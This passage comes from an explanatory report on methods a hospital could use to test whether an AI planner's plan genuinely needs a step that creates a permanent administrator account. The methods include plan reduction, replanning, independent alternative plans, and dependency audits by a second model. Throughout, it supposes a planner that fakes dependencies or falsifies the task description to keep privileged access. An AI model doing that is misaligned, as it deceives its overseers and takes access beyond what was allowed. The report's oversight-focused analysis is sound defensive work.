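The greedy procedure is fast, but it can leave useless steps behind. Proving that no more steps can be removed requires ruling out every combination of steps, and a plan with 40 steps has more than a trillion combinations. Good algorithms skip most of them, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every plan. Finding the reduced plan with the lowest total cost is also NP-hard.

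Most plans in practice are easier to reduce than the worst case. In *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning*, Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2023) turned the search for the cheapest reduction into a planning problem, in which a planner goes through the original plan and carries out or skips each step. They tested this on 700 plans for problems from planning competitions. Their most successful version solved 689 within half an hour each, and 283 of the plans contained steps whose removal lowered the plan's cost.

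Redundant steps are common even when no one has a reason to add them. In *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (2025), the same researchers report that about half the steps were redundant in plans that some fast planners produced for certain kinds of problem. Finding a redundant step in the hospital's plan would be a good reason to delete it, but only weak evidence of manipulation.

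Some steps are easy to prove necessary. A step has to stay if it is the only one in the plan that supplies something required by the goal or by another step that has to stay. Salerno and colleagues use this reasoning to speed up their search. For the locked database, it gives a correct but misleading result. Only step 4 moves patients to the new system, and only step 5 supplies the key that step 4 needs, so both have to stay. This proves that every shortened version of this plan includes the account, but it doesn't cover a different plan in which step 2 creates the key.

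### Delta debugging

Delta debugging needs only a way to try a shortened plan and see whether it works, whereas the methods described so far need a formal description of what each step requires and produces. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed delta debugging in the late 1990s to find which part of a program's input, or which recent change to its code, was causing a failure.

The method cuts a list into a few large pieces and tries leaving out each one. If the result being studied still occurs without a piece, that piece was irrelevant and can go. If no large piece can go, the method cuts the list into smaller pieces and tries again, until it is testing single items.

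For a plan, the result to preserve is success, so the hospital would keep discarding groups of steps as long as patients still ended up on the new system with accurate records. If most of a plan's 200 steps were unnecessary, discarding 50 at a time would take far fewer trials than removing them one by one. With only five steps, the hospital might as well test each one separately.

Delta debugging stops when it can't remove any single remaining step. It might remove the steps that lock and unlock the records if both fell in the same piece, but it isn't guaranteed to. Each trial also needs a fresh copy of the system, because the previous trial may have changed the records.

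### When the order is the problem

Deleting a step can break a plan just because the remaining steps are in the wrong order. Suppose the switch uses a login that comes with the planner's account, and a later step gives the IT staff their own logins. If the hospital removes the account from the plan, the switch fails because the staff don't have their logins yet. Giving them the logins before the switch would fix the problem.

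Olz and Bercher (2019), in *Eliminating Redundant Actions in Partially Ordered Plans*, give an abstract example in which the four steps left after a deletion fail in one order and work in another. They warn that simply deleting a step and checking what is left will very often give a negative answer even though a solution exists.

Letting the reviewer repair the order after removing a step makes the test fairer but harder. In a plan with a completely fixed order, it is easy to check whether a single step can be removed. Olz and Bercher proved that the same check is NP-complete for a partial-order plan if the reviewer may add ordering constraints afterwards.

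The hospital has more ways to repair the plan if it first removes needless ordering constraints. If the plan puts the switch before the staff logins, and nothing in either step requires that order, the hospital has to drop the constraint before it can swap them. Muise treats an ordering as relevant only if the plan could fail without it, which amounts to a deletion test for the order itself. For example, in a plan to get cash, pay for lunch with it and phone a friend, only the order of the first two steps matters.

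Sometimes there is good reason to keep the original order, though. Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026), in *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, point out that spacecraft operators may prefer skipping a few tasks to sending up a new, unverified sequence of commands. Their method cuts an approved plan to fit a smaller budget by dropping the least valuable goals, without adding or moving any steps. The better of their two versions solved 246 of 266 test problems within 30 minutes each. A hospital whose security team had spent weeks on the planner's proposal might also want to change as little as possible.

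### Replanning without the account

Replanning lacks that advantage but gives a more informative answer. It tests what any plan could achieve, regardless of how the first plan works.

*Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presents a tool for questions of this kind. The user lists properties they would like a plan to have, which can concern how the plan works as well as its results. In one example, two trucks with limited fuel deliver packages, and one property is that the red truck avoids a particular road. When the user asks why the truck uses that road, the tool can answer that avoiding it would prevent one truck from delivering two particular packages. "No step 5" is the same type of property as "the red truck avoids this road".

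The answers rely on two definitions:

- A **minimal unsolvable subset** is a set of wishes that no plan can satisfy together, although some plan could satisfy them if the user gave up any one of them.
- A **minimal correction set** is a set of wishes whose removal makes the rest achievable, where giving up only some of them would not be enough.

*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) illustrates minimal unsolvable subsets and minimal correction sets with a parent who wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Dinner and the match clash because both happen in the evening, so they form a minimal unsolvable subset. Giving up either would solve the problem, so there are two minimal correction sets, one containing only dinner and the other only the match. Shopping is in neither because it doesn't conflict with anything.

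The hospital has three wishes:

- **Accurate copy:** the hospital knows that the copied records are accurate.
- **Switch:** patients use the new system.
- **No step 5:** the plan does not include the administrator account.

In the locked database example, if the task description includes the IT department's ability to create keys, a planner can satisfy all three wishes. No subset of the wishes is then unsolvable, so the tie in the original plan was unnecessary.

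Suppose the software really accepts the switch only from the planner's account. The hospital can then have either the switch or a plan without step 5, but not both, so these two wishes form a minimal unsolvable subset. The hospital can resolve the conflict by giving up the switch and keeping its old system, or by dropping its objection to the account. It could still have an accurate copy either way, because the copy isn't part of the conflict.

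The hospital also has to check that the wanted goals are achievable when the account is allowed. If nobody could move the patients even with the account, the switch itself would be unsolvable, and the objection to step 5 would not be the obstacle. So under the task description used, a tie is genuine if some plan reaches the wanted goals but no plan does so without step 5.

Testing a claimed dependency takes only two searches, one with the condition "no step 5" and one without. If the search with the condition fails, the hospital can drop its other wishes one at a time to find out which conflict with the condition. Listing every conflict would be much more work, because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of wishes. One task that Fouilhé and colleagues used had 19 goals, 224 minimal unsolvable subsets and 313 minimal correction sets.

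As with any refusal, the hospital should rule out the result as well as the step. "The planner never has an administrator account" is therefore a safer condition than "no step 5". *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler et al.) extended the method to a formal language that can express conditions like this one, which cover the whole course of a plan.

### Adding a cost limit

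With unlimited money and time, the hospital could avoid almost any dependency, if necessary by writing its own appointment software. Eifler and Hoffmann's definition therefore counts a sequence of steps as a plan only if its total cost stays within a limit.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cheapest plan with the account costs 95 and the cheapest plan without it costs 108. The verdict then depends on the budget:

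| Cost limit | Is there a plan with the account? | Is there a plan without it? | What the test reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | No | No | The wanted goals are out of reach anyway |
| 100 | Yes | No | The tie is genuine |
| 110 | Yes | Yes | The tie is unnecessary |

The database design is the same in every row. A planner could make an avoidable dependency look genuine by exaggerating the cost of letting the IT department hold the key, or by persuading the hospital to set a tight budget.

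For this reason, the hospital learns more from the difference of 13 than from a yes-or-no answer. If costs and harms are in the same units and the two plans are otherwise equally good, it should accept the extra 13 whenever it expects the account to do more harm than that. Engineers who disagree about whether the two plans are comparable can also discuss a specific figure.

That number depends on how thoroughly the planner searched. If the planner stops at the first plan it finds without the account, a better one may exist, in which case 13 overstates the burden of refusing the account. The hospital can reduce this risk by searching longer or by replanning with a different planner.

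### Do these explanations help people?

In the main user study, *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022) by Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, people tried to find good plans for delivering packages, organising a parent's afternoon and running a rover on Mars. They couldn't satisfy every wish, so they had to work out which combinations were possible. Each of the three problems had 100 participants, half of whom could ask why a plan did not satisfy a particular wish. Participants earned a bonus for better plans.

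Participants who could ask questions did better on average in all three problems. The difference was statistically significant throughout the parent's afternoon problem and after the first 15 minutes of the delivery problem. It wasn't significant for the Mars rover problem, which had the most conflicts. Participants rated the explanations about 6 out of 7 for helpfulness.

Eifler and colleagues excluded people who had access to the questions but never asked any. This makes sense for measuring the effect of using explanations, but it may have left more diligent people in the group with access than in the other group, and so made the explanations look better than they are.

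Fouilhé and colleagues then tested whether a language model makes the explanations easier to use. In their system, a conventional planning program finds the conflicts, while the language model interprets the user's questions and puts the answers into ordinary English. They gave 66 people this version and 65 people a version with fixed questions and template answers. The groups averaged 20.8 and 20.5 out of 27, respectively, and the difference was not significant. But users of the language model found the explanations significantly more helpful.

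A hospital should be careful with that result, because people can find an explanation more helpful without making better decisions. The division of labour is still sensible, since the language model reports a conflict that another program has calculated and doesn't have to judge whether one step needs another. It could misreport the conflict, though, and Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how accurately it summarised the explanations.

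In both studies, the planning program worked from a correct description of the task, so neither shows how well people would do if a planner gave false reasons for a dependency.

### Separating mixed code changes

Code is easier to test than most plans because developers can rerun a program after every change. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents RucTangle, a tool that uses this to split a coding agent's large, mixed set of changes into a series of commits, which are smaller sets that developers record one after another. Each commit should serve one purpose and leave the code able to run.

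RucTangle works as follows:

1. An AI agent sorts the changes by purpose and proposes an order for the commits.
2. The tool checks that every change belongs to exactly one commit. It then applies the commits in order and tests the code after each.
3. If the code stops running, the tool tries another order. If that doesn't help, an agent gets up to two attempts to regroup the changes. As a last resort, the tool merges neighbouring commits until the code runs.

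When the changes have broken something that used to work, the tool also searches the finished series for the commit responsible.

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three edits to a program that stores data. Edit A changes how much the program writes to its log. Edit B replaces "local" with "sqlite" in the list of available storage methods, and edit C changes the default method from "local" to "sqlite". Applying B without C leaves the default set to a method that is no longer on the list, and applying C without B sets it to one that isn't on the list yet. The program fails either way, so B and C have to go in the same commit, while A can go in its own.

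The researchers tested RucTangle on 131 sets of changes that an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had made to Python projects. In all 131 resulting series, the code ran after every commit. With four other methods, 20.6% to 37.4% of the series contained at least one commit after which the code did not run. A tool could get a perfect score by putting everything into one commit, but RucTangle did this for only 0.8% of the sets and typically produced eight commits.

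Here, "runs" requires the project's tests to load but not to pass, so a commit can leave the program running but wrong. RucTangle also did well when Jiang and colleagues looked at test results separately. On average, 1.7% of the tests that passed at the end had failed temporarily along the way, compared with 16.4% to 32.4% for the other methods.

Separating changes should help a maintainer see what they are being asked to accept. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which people answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it in separate groups. If the code runs after every commit, the maintainer can stop at any point, but they may not be able to skip a commit in the middle, since later ones may use what it added. AtomicCommitBench, a set of tests that Jiang and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing partial rejection. It reverses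 one commit at a time in the finished code and checks which tests then fail.

RucTangle also has to end with exactly the code that the agent wrote, so it sorts the changes without looking for a less coupled design. In its own example, edits B and C have to stay together only because B *replaces* the old storage method. If B added "sqlite" and left "local" on the list, the program would run with or without C, and a maintainer could accept the new method but refuse to make it the default. RucTangle can't make this change because it would alter the final code. If an agent had tied an unwanted change to a wanted one in the same way, RucTangle would correctly keep them together. A commit that still mixes two purposes after untangling is therefore a good place to ask for a different design.

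The study also shows how a wrong explanation can still mislead after a good test. An agent had deleted some line breaks that a program's help text needed, and RucTangle found the commit responsible. But the agent's commit message called the line breaks "redundant". In one repair attempt, another AI agent repeatedly proposed restoring them, kept returning to the message, and ran out of steps without changing anything. A hospital could make the same mistake if it ran a deletion test successfully and then dismissed the result because of the planner's explanation.

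### Who describes the task?

Replanning can only use the steps in the task description. If the planner writes that description, it can leave out the IT department's ability to create keys, or add a false rule that only the planner may create them. Either change is enough to make the search find no plan that avoids the account, a result that is correct for the description the planner wrote.

The decision-support system in *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) suggests one way to find such a line. The user proposes an alternative, and the system returns either the nearest plan that works or the smallest set of facts that rules the alternative out. In the paper's example, a fire chief wants to send both small and big engines to a fire. The system's explanation is that sending the small engines makes the big ones unavailable.

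RADAR-X assumes that its own description is right and that the chief needs correcting. The hospital can't assume this, but it can use the same kind of answer to test the planner's description. If the hospital proposes a plan in which the IT department creates the key, the planner has to name the fact that would make this impossible, and someone in the IT department can say whether it is true.

The hospital also has to list all its goals, including safety requirements, before anyone starts removing steps. A backup of the old records contributes nothing to the switch if everything goes well, so it may look redundant in a deletion test. If the hospital forgets to list accurate records as a goal, step 3, which checks the copy, will look redundant too.

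### Plans in ordinary language

AI planners often write in ordinary sentences and leave out most of what each step requires and produces. A formal test requires somebody to translate the plan into formal terms, and the translation can be wrong. Suppose the hospital says it doesn't want "a permanent administrator account" and a program records this as "nobody may have an administrator account". The new database needs an administrator, so no plan will satisfy the condition, and an avoidable dependency will look genuine.

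There is little evidence on how often this would happen. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 of their users' questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly, but those questions mostly concerned goals already in the system. The researchers did not test the part that turns a new wish into a formal condition, which the hospital would need to express its objection to the account. They had switched that part off so that everyone would work on the same problem.

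### Steps that are too risky to try

The hospital can delete step 5 and run the rest of the plan on dummy records, but it can't send real patients to appointments that might not exist or cancel the contract for the old system as a test. For steps like these, it has to rely on a description of the task or on a copy of the system that may differ from the real one.

A successful rehearsal therefore lowers the chance that the dependency is real, but not to zero. If removing the account could do a lot of damage, even a small remaining chance can be enough to keep it in the plan, as the earlier calculation with a damaging remainder showed. The hospital could reduce that damage by keeping the old system running and moving one small clinic first, without creating the account. If the switch fails there, the clinic's staff can go back to the old system the same day, and the other departments will not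 have moved.

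## Do independent alternative plans expose false coupling?

A hospital that doubts that the switch requires the administrator account can ask someone else to plan the same job without the account. This replanning needs no formal task description, so it works even for plans written in ordinary language. Drexler's open agency model also relies on rival plans.

The procedure is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tried it on ties that a planner made to protect a step. Its value depends on whether a second planner would overlook the same designs as the first. The evidence on this comes from an experiment with human programmers and measurements of AI systems on other tasks, such as answering questions and writing code.

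### Commissioning a second plan

The hospital could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the goal, the safety requirements and the relevant facts about its systems. Someone other than the first planner should do this, because a false rule here would mislead every later planner.
2. State the objection as an outcome to avoid, such as "no outside system keeps administrator access after the move".
3. Give both to an alternative planner, but not the first plan, and ask for a complete plan.
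4. Try the new plan on dummy records and check it for unwanted steps of its own.
5. Compare its cost, duration and risks with those of the first plan.

The hospital withholds the first plan because a planner that sees the locked database may treat the lock as part of the job and look only for another way to get the key from step 5. A planner that starts from the goal might not lock the database at all, or might have the IT department create the key in step 2.

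If the new plan works without the account, the job does not require it. The claim that the account is necessary covers every possible plan, so one working counterexample refutes it, even one from a mediocre planner. The hospital can still prefer the first plan if the new one costs too much, but having a usable alternative limits how much harm the first planner can attach to its plan.

Failing to find a plan proves much less, because the alternative planner may have missed one that exists.

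### How much three planners add

Suppose that a plan without the account exists and that each alternative planner has a 0.6 chance of finding it. If three planners succeed or fail independently, all three miss it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so at least one finds it with probability 0.936. If they always fail together, the probability stays at 0.6.

Real planners probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that in a quarter of cases the plan needs an idea that none of the three planners would find, and in the rest each planner independently finds it with probability 0.8. Each planner still succeeds 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the time, but at least one of the three succeeds only 0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) = 0.744 of the time. Adding more planners of the same kind could not raise this above 0.75.

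The last column of the table is for a hospital that began by thinking such a plan was as likely as not to exist.

| How the three planners fail | Chance that at least one finds an existing plan | Chance that a plan exists after all three fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.936 | 6% |
| Sometimes for a shared reason | 0.744 | 20% |
| Always together | 0.6 | 29% |

A hospital that wrongly assumes independence will therefore be too quick to accept the tie as genuine.

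### Programs that fail together

Software engineers have faced this problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer. This is very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

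Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether radar reflections came from a threatening object. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. In the million tests that followed, six programs never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, that would have happened on only about 126.

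About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. One explanation Knight and Leveson suggested is that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people who never communicate still make mistakes in the same places. Similarly, several planners might assume that moving patients requires an administrator account because most migration guides use one.

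In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. Forty-eight programs passed the initial tests. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, and using different agents or programming languages did not remove the shared failures.

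Still, majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million tests. The hospital also has an easier task than a voting system. A vote goes wrong when two of the three programs fail, but the hospital can test each plan and needs only one that works, so the most important figure for it is how often *all* the planners fail.

### How alike are AI models?

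Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' wrong answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. In one set, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In the other set, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

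Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two good models often agree just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means complete agreement. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more capable models were more similar to each other.

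Models also gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a smaller model from its own family and 67% for a larger model from another company. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the smaller model had scored 41% and the larger one 51%. Across nine judges, the preference for similar models remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A hospital that uses an AI model to compare two plans should therefore avoid using a model that closely resembles either planner.

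The trend towards similarity may not have continued. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared text that models wrote in 2024 and 2026 and found that the models had not become more alike, although each had become more repetitive. Both 2025 studies also used multiple-choice questions, while a planner has to come up with its own options.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. They converted the answers to numerical representations of their meaning and measured how close these were. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 71% to 82%. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

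Those percentages exaggerate how uniform the ideas are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers to the same prompt typically score 70% to 72% even when they express different ideas, because they share a topic and a format. The original answers were still more alike than the shared topic and format would explain, but there was no human comparison group, and people might favour the river too.

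When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the time prompt with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. The models made 36 other comparisons, but most of these appeared only when a model offered several metaphors in one answer. This suggests the hospital should ask each planner for several designs, since a request for one may return only the standard template.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. An estimate of that rate based on how often each pair of models failed together was only 2.3%.

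A hospital that measures only pairs of planners can be misled, because pairwise failure rates don't determine how often three or more planners fail together. Suppose three planners each fail 40% of the time and the failures of any two are uncorrelated. All three could fail together anywhere from never to 16% of the time. If their failures were fully independent, the figure would be 6.4%.

Chen also found that a varied group of models can answer questions that its best member misses. On one set of hard multiple-choice questions, the best of 15 models answered 85% correctly, and at least one model was right on 97%. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky guesses. When Chen asked a set of science questions without listing possible answers, which is closer to how planning works, all the models failed on the same 12.7%.

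### Ways to make planners more independent

Getting the alternative plans from different developers' models helps, but not by much. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems, then combined the programs in groups of five by majority vote. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model.

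Company names are a poor guide to which models to combine. In Chen's tests, errors were only slightly more correlated within a model family than between families. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no clear difference on estimation questions. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring independence directly, and again whenever a model changes. The hospital could do this by giving the planners old projects for which its engineers already know a plan without the unwanted step, and counting how often all the planners miss that plan.

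Comparing how different the plans look would be a poor test of whether the planners are independent. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 models and found that pairs whose answers differed most in meaning made the same mistakes about as often as pairs whose answers differed least. A measure based on how well two models' answers compress together predicted shared failure better. Shared failure was about half as high for the least similar pairs as for the most similar ones. But this is a modest relationship across many models, so it can't show that two particular planners are independent.

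**Different information.** Using five companies' models won't help if every planner reads that only the first planner may create keys. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* makes the same point about software, where mixing models does not protect against an error in the shared specification. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project in which engineers wrote two specifications independently and compared them before anyone started programming. The hospital could ask the IT department and the software supplier to describe separately who can create keys, and look into any disagreement. There is little evidence on how much this would help AI planners.

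Changing only the wording of the request does little to make the alternatives differ. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, asking for unconventional solutions hardly changed which tests the programs failed. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for something unexpected could cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

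Giving the planner more freedom may work better. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), AI agents tested a hypothesis on a fixed dataset and chose how to clean the data and which statistical methods to use. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams in similar studies. Both the model and the persona researchers gave it affected the results. However, planners that reach different conclusions can still share a blind spot.

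The hospital could first collect plans from planners working separately. If those plans fail, it could show them to another planner and ask for a different approach. Fithian (2026), in *Don't Repeat Yourself*, had models write a series of solutions to each programming problem, each time showing them their previous attempts and asking for a different one. After models were trained on these solutions, their chance of getting at least one of 100 attempts right rose by 11 to 12.5 percentage points on three benchmarks.

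**Human planners.** A person's plan may add more than one from another AI model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading companies' models, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models resembled one another more than human stories did. These results may not apply to plans, though, and people also make the same mistakes as one another, as Knight and Leveson's students did. The best choice may be one of the hospital's own engineers, who also knows things about its systems that no model has read.

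### A weaker planner may miss a real constraint

The alternative plan might look simpler only because its author overlooked something. Suppose the new plan has the IT department hold the key, but nobody has arranged for staff to be on duty when the switch runs at night. The new plan would fail for a reason the first planner had understood.

This is why the hospital tests a plan before counting it as a counterexample. It can also ask the first planner what would go wrong with the plan. If the answer is "nobody can enter the key at 2 a.m.", the hospital may be able to fix that by changing the staff rota. A repaired plan that works refutes the claim just as well as one that worked the first time.

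Agreement among several alternative planners can't replace testing. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on tests of unusual cases. Planners are therefore most likely to share a mistake where a rare constraint matters, such as an appointment that someone changes during the switch.

Choosing stronger planners reduces such mistakes but could also make them more alike, if the pattern in the 2025 studies holds for planning. But Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways on code. For a search that needs only one success, it seems reasonable to choose capable planners first and then look for differences among them.

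### The first planner may know something the others do not

The first planner may have spent days examining the hospital's systems and found that the new software rejects switches from staff accounts. A second planner that doesn't know this could produce a plan that fails, or one that seems to work only because the dummy system is too simple.

The hospital can ask the first planner to list the facts behind the tie, then check them and add the true ones to the description everyone receives. It should leave out the first planner's design choices. For example, it should include the fact that the software rejects staff accounts, but not that the key comes from step 5, which the first planner chose. The hospital can also give the alternative planner the same read-only access to its systems.

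Sometimes a planner, like an experienced engineer, has good reasons that it cannot put into words. The hospital could then allow more time for testing, or try the alternative in one small clinic. But if the hospital kept a step just because the planner claimed to have such reasons, any planner could protect any step by making the same claim.

### The cost of complete plans

Writing the extra plans is now the cheaper part. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that producing N independent programs used to cost about N times as much as producing one, and that language models have made each one much cheaper. The hospital can also stop at the first plan that works. If it asked for up to three plans in the earlier example with independent planners, it would need 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 on average.

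Checking the plans still takes a lot of work, because engineers have to set up dummy records, run the steps and compare the risks. The hospital can reduce this work by asking for a new version of only the disputed part, but that part has to include the step that creates the coupling. If the hospital keeps step 2 as written and asks for another way to carry out step 4, the database will still be locked and the new planner will still need the key. The request should cover steps 2, 4 and 5 together.

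Even this check would be excessive for a step that does little harm. But a permanent administrator account could expose every patient's records, so finding out whether the hospital can do without one would be worth a few days of an engineer's time.

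## Can a second model audit the dependencies?

Asking a second AI model to check the dependencies in a plan takes much less work than commissioning and testing several new plans, but the second model will miss some false dependencies and object to some genuine ones. The audit is theoretical, and nobody appears to have tried it on dependencies that a planner added to influence a reviewer. The evidence on how well it might work comes from tests of AI models on related tasks, such as judging which steps in a recipe depend on each other.

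### The procedure

A dependency audit of the hospital's plan could go as follows:

1. List every dependency that the plan states, including any that it only implies, for example by making a step wait for a milestone.
2. Require the planner to name what passes from the earlier step to the later one, such as a file, a key or a permission.
3. Give the auditor the goal, the facts about the hospital's systems and the steps, but not the planner's reasons. Ask about one pair of steps at a time.
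4. Ask about each pair in both directions: "Must step 5 happen before step 4?" and "Must step 4 happen after step 5?" The questions mean the same thing, so if the answers differ, at least one is wrong.
5. Mix in some dependencies that the hospital's engineers know to be false and some that they know to be genuine, and count how many of each the auditor rejects.

Naming what one step passes to another gives the IT department a specific claim to check, which the order of the steps alone does not. *FABLE* (2025), which tests how well models follow recipes, travel routes and plans, records the order of the steps in one graph and what each step creates, changes or uses in a separate graph.

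The planner's reasons can also appear in the steps. A title such as "Create the account needed for the switch" includes the planner's claim that the switch requires the account, so someone should shorten it to "Create an administrator account".

The planted dependencies measure the auditor's accuracy well only if there are enough of them. If it catches 16 out of 20 false ones, its true detection rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 90%. The hospital would get a better estimate by pooling results from many plans. The planted dependencies also need to be as plausible as a planner's own, or the auditor will look better than it is.

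### What kind of evidence supports a dependency?

*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to record how we know that one step relied on another in a task an AI agent has already carried out. In one example, an agent reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. The confirmation is valid only if the price is still current, but an ordinary log just lists the three actions in order.

GRADE gives each dependency one of three grades. The last column applies them to a rehearsal of the hospital's plan on dummy records.

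| Grade | Basis | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | The ordinary log shows the steps using the same thing | Step 5 writes a key file and step 4 reads it |
| Declared | Extra logging records reads and writes that the ordinary log leaves out | Engineers add logging to the database and find that step 4 uses the key |
| Inferred | No log shows the access, so the link rests on an assumption | Step 4 came after step 5, so it probably needed it |

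GRADE's "declared" should not be confused with "declared-only", because it requires a record of what happened.

Inferred dependencies can be almost worthless. The weakest assumption Zhao considers is that every step relied on all the steps before it. That gives ten dependencies for any five-step plan, whatever the steps do.

Even an observed dependency shows only that two steps used the same thing, and the later step might have worked without it. Zhao also tested whether the recovered dependencies helped predict which tasks failed. In six collections of agent runs, they were not clearly better predictors than counterfeit dependencies, which linked each step to the same number of earlier sources, but different ones. This gives the hospital a reason to follow up a suspicious log entry with a deletion test, though it doesn't show that the recovered dependencies were wrong.

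### How well do models judge dependencies?

*CaT-Bench* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), an early test of this skill from the time of GPT-4o, asked models 2,840 yes-or-no questions about steps in 57 recipes. Half of the questions were about dependent steps and half about independent ones. In a recipe for strawberry shortcakes, for example, the cook has to put the dough on a baking tray before cooling the cakes on a rack, but doesn't have to add sugar to the dough before beating the cream for the filling.

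Lal and colleagues reported the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, which for dependent pairs is the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, which is the share of real dependencies that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o recognised 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones. Its F1 score was 0.67 for dependent pairs and 0.30 for independent pairs, an average of 0.49. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

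Without worked examples or explanations, the best model scored about 0.6. Asking models to explain each answer after giving it raised the best score to 0.73, and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, reached 0.80. Most models, including o1-preview, were better at recognising dependence than independence.

An auditing model that predicts dependence too readily will confirm the false dependencies it is supposed to find. At GPT-4o's rate, it would confirm 81% of them. The same error matters less in cooking, because a cook who follows an unnecessary order usually still gets a good meal.

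The models' answers were also inconsistent. GPT-4o changed its answer for about one pair in five when the question switched between "before" and "after", and Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for more than half. Inconsistency is a good reason to recheck a pair, but consistency is little evidence that the answers are correct, because an auditor that always answers "yes" is also consistent.

The order of the list also affected the answers. When the researchers swapped two independent steps in a recipe, the right answer was still "no", but GPT-4o gave the same answer only 48% of the time. The hospital could therefore also show the auditor the steps in a different order. Models that compare two answers can have a similar problem. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that swapping the order of the answers reversed 55.4% of the verdicts from four older families of models.

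### Newer tests

There appear to be no published CaT-Bench scores for models released in 2025 or 2026. Results on related tasks are more encouraging. *Bridging Tool Dependencies and Domain Knowledge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 4 exceeded 80% precision and recall at finding dependencies between software tools from documentation. Such documentation usually describes what a tool needs and produces, which supports asking the planner for the same information. In *ISO-Bench* (2025), which shows models one step as a picture and others as text, most models did slightly better on "after" questions than on "before" questions.

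Detecting planted dependencies closely resembles a test that has been run on mathematical solutions. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 correct solutions and replaced one step in each with a plausible version that didn't follow from the earlier steps. They asked three models whether the replacement followed, then asked the same about the original step.

| Model | Broken steps flagged | Sound steps flagged |
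|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% |

When the models were asked to find the broken step in a whole solution, they picked the right one only 56% to 68% of the time. This favours asking about one dependency at a time, but false alarms then add up. A typical solution had 13 steps, so a model that flags 11% of sound steps would raise more than one false alarm per solution on average. The task also differs from a dependency audit, because a step can follow from earlier ones without needing all of them.

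Some tests of planning wouldn't reveal a bias towards dependence. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026) includes a task about how one step enables another. Its scoring rules list "claiming independence" among the answers that are mostly wrong, which suggests that the task covers only real dependencies and that a model could do very well on it without recognising a false one.

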